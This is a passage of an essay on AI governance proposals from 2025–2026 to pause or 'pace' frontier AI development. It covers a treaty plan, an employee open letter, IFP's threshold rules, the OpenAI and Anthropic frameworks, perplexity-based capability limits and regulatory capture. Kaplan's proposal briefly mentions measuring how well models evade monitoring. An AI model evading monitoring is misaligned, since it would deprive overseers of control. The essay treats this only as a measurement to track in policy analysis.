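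The United States and China would lead the treaty through an executive council. The authors estimate that an American pause alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would last perhaps a couple of years. The treaty would therefore deny chips to countries that stayed out and respond to violations with diplomacy, then sanctions, then unspecified means of disrupting the offending project.

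Their answer to Ball's other two objections is weaker. They would lift the restrictions after researchers had spent years building a record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But researchers would have to build that record on systems weaker than the ones in question. Another possible condition for lifting the ban is a "globally-monitored AI development project", which sounds a good deal like Ball's cartel. They reply that on the present course, one to ten people might control superintelligence. That is a fair criticism of the present course, but it doesn't make their own project safe.

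They openly acknowledge other drawbacks. People would lose the benefits of better AI, the United States would give up its lead, and inspections could leak secrets. Governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers and data centres. Industry and financial markets would lose money, and the paper's main text does not say who would compensate them. Part of the hardware problem that Belrose raised in 2023 would also remain, because a country that broke the treaty could move quickly if the chips still existed. Dismantling the chips and their supply chain might delay such a country by a decade or more.

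Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but would become less so as companies found ways to improve models without larger training runs. They said the political will did not exist and proposed starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Opponents can still fairly object that no government has agreed to a halt, but a plan for one now exists.

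### Asking governments for the tools

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins, employees of the leading American AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The total later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", which means using AI to do the research that produces better AI.

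The signatories wanted to prepare ways to coordinate a slowdown later, as Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their reason was that competition puts pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Two labs may both prefer that both slow down, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race unless something binds them to slow down.

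The signatories demanded a mechanism but did not describe one. Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". The demand had no threshold or date, but they had identified what was missing and said who should pay for it. The Swedish seismologists who wanted a permanent expert group on nuclear tests had done much the same in the 1970s.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, then tried to fill in the details. Two of its staff, Fist and Khan, asked what "pacing" means. In its full report, IFP said the word could cover many policies and proposed an if-then rule. Experts would first specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to shift staff and chips into making AI safer or getting existing AI to more users.

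In an invented example, a lab where AI systems came to do 95% of the research with little human review might have to move a fifth of its chips from that research to safety work. IFP set no actual thresholds. It also left open whether the government should try to influence where the freed resources go, and how long policymakers have to decide.

Instead it listed 23 preparatory measures that it thought worthwhile even if the risks turn out to be small. One is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests AI models. Others would pay for verification technology, including a data centre whose use outsiders could fully check. The list also includes ensuring that companies can build data centres in America and extending the American lead over China. Scher and colleagues would give up that lead, so people who agree on "pacing"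 may want nearly opposite policies.

IFP argued for planning early because, if serious harm came first, a frightened public might push politicians into badly designed measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Sri Lanka's fertiliser ban shows that this danger is real. IFP was predicting what an unprepared government would do, which is different from arguing that advocates owe a plan.

There may not be much time to work out a plan. IFP reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI could do all of their companies' research and development by 2028. By comparison, governments adopted the comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, 20 years after the expert group on nuclear testing began work.

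In September 2026, a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify, while stressing that governments should still act. About six weeks earlier, company employees had asked government to develop the tools.

### The companies' drafts

In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a framework for regulating advanced AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, found that OpenAI described preemption, under which federal law overrides state laws, in far more detail than measurements, thresholds or assessors. Anthropic (2026) said it was more confident about some parts of its framework than others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted AI models to undergo technical testing as aircraft do, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block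 dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted the tests to be mandatory.

According to LawAI, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 came out of months of negotiation between two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican who wanted preemption, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Trahan wrote that the announcement of the cybersecurity capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support the bill. In Kingdon's terms, an event in the problem stream brought a second sponsor to a proposal that already needed one.

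In November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs with access like an employee's, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and powers to pace the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that federal rules should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further. Complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from being sued.

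This demand specified most of the mechanisms of a restriction, though it was far from statutory text. It was also much milder than the Statement. Amodei believes careful developers can make the risks very small, while Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

OpenAI's leaders went further in one respect, by proposing limits on how capable AI may become. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued that limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people should loosen only as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Labs would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check,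 or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, a Canadian education researcher, concluded in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's piece that the proposal was a fancy way of saying there are no limits (Downes 2026).

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Altman and Brockman did suggest a unit of measurement, perplexity, which their chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had put forward on 22 November. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a perfect predictor would score 1. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each word fragment that might come next. Suppose it gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three fragments that actually followed. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely fragments.

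Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's own unpublished code was about 0.99. OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, labs would not cross a first limit until their monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

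Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve, compared loss with the company's index of overall ability, and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But he thought loss was a poor basis for a limit. Labs measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it does not reflect what the model later learns through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results on tasks.

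| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

An agreement among the labs not to go below a loss of 0.89 would have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Kaplan warned that such a cap would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, possibly "a more dangerous path". A lab could also change its measured loss by altering how it trains or how it formats the test. The negotiators over CFCs faced a similar problem when they considered limiting production without limiting consumption. Scher and colleagues would avoid this gap by counting all the operations used in training, though they would then have to deal with better algorithms.

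The labs also test their models on different private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI is not equivalent to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic. Outsiders can compare how fast the two labs' losses fall but not their levels, and setting a common limit would require a shared scale. Kaplan proposed combining measures of general ability, how well models evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wanted outside evaluators. Pachocki was still arguing for "a stopping point" in an interview published on 7 December, and neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier.

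### Regulatory capture

The companies that a restriction would bind are now helping to write it, which exposes them to the charge of regulatory capture, meaning that an industry has gained control of the rules or the regulator meant to restrain it, often to keep out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy". Rules with a high fixed cost can keep out competitors without forbidding competition. If compliance cost a hypothetical $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while a company with $100 million would spend half.

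One answer to the charge of regulatory capture is to exempt small companies. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for smaller firms not working at the frontier. His insistence on keeping state laws and liability also counts against the charge, since a company trying to capture its regulator would probably want protection from both. However, the exemption protects a small company only until it gets close to the frontier, when it starts to threaten Anthropic.

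OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious labs fall behind. This may well be true, but a company trying to hold back its rivals would say the same. The think tank found that OpenAI had worked out in detail how to be free of state laws in its June framework but left the safety measurements vague, which gives the charge more support.

Companies also control much of the evidence that others would need to write better rules. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. One example of outside access is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent evaluator. METR could share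 its main conclusions about risk and say where Anthropic had removed material, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

That is a respectable reason, given the race both organisations worry about, but readers cannot tell how much of the redacted material it covers. The committees on CFCs could turn to companies that hoped to sell a replacement and so had a motive to contradict the manufacturer, whereas an AI lab's competitors are racing to build the same thing.
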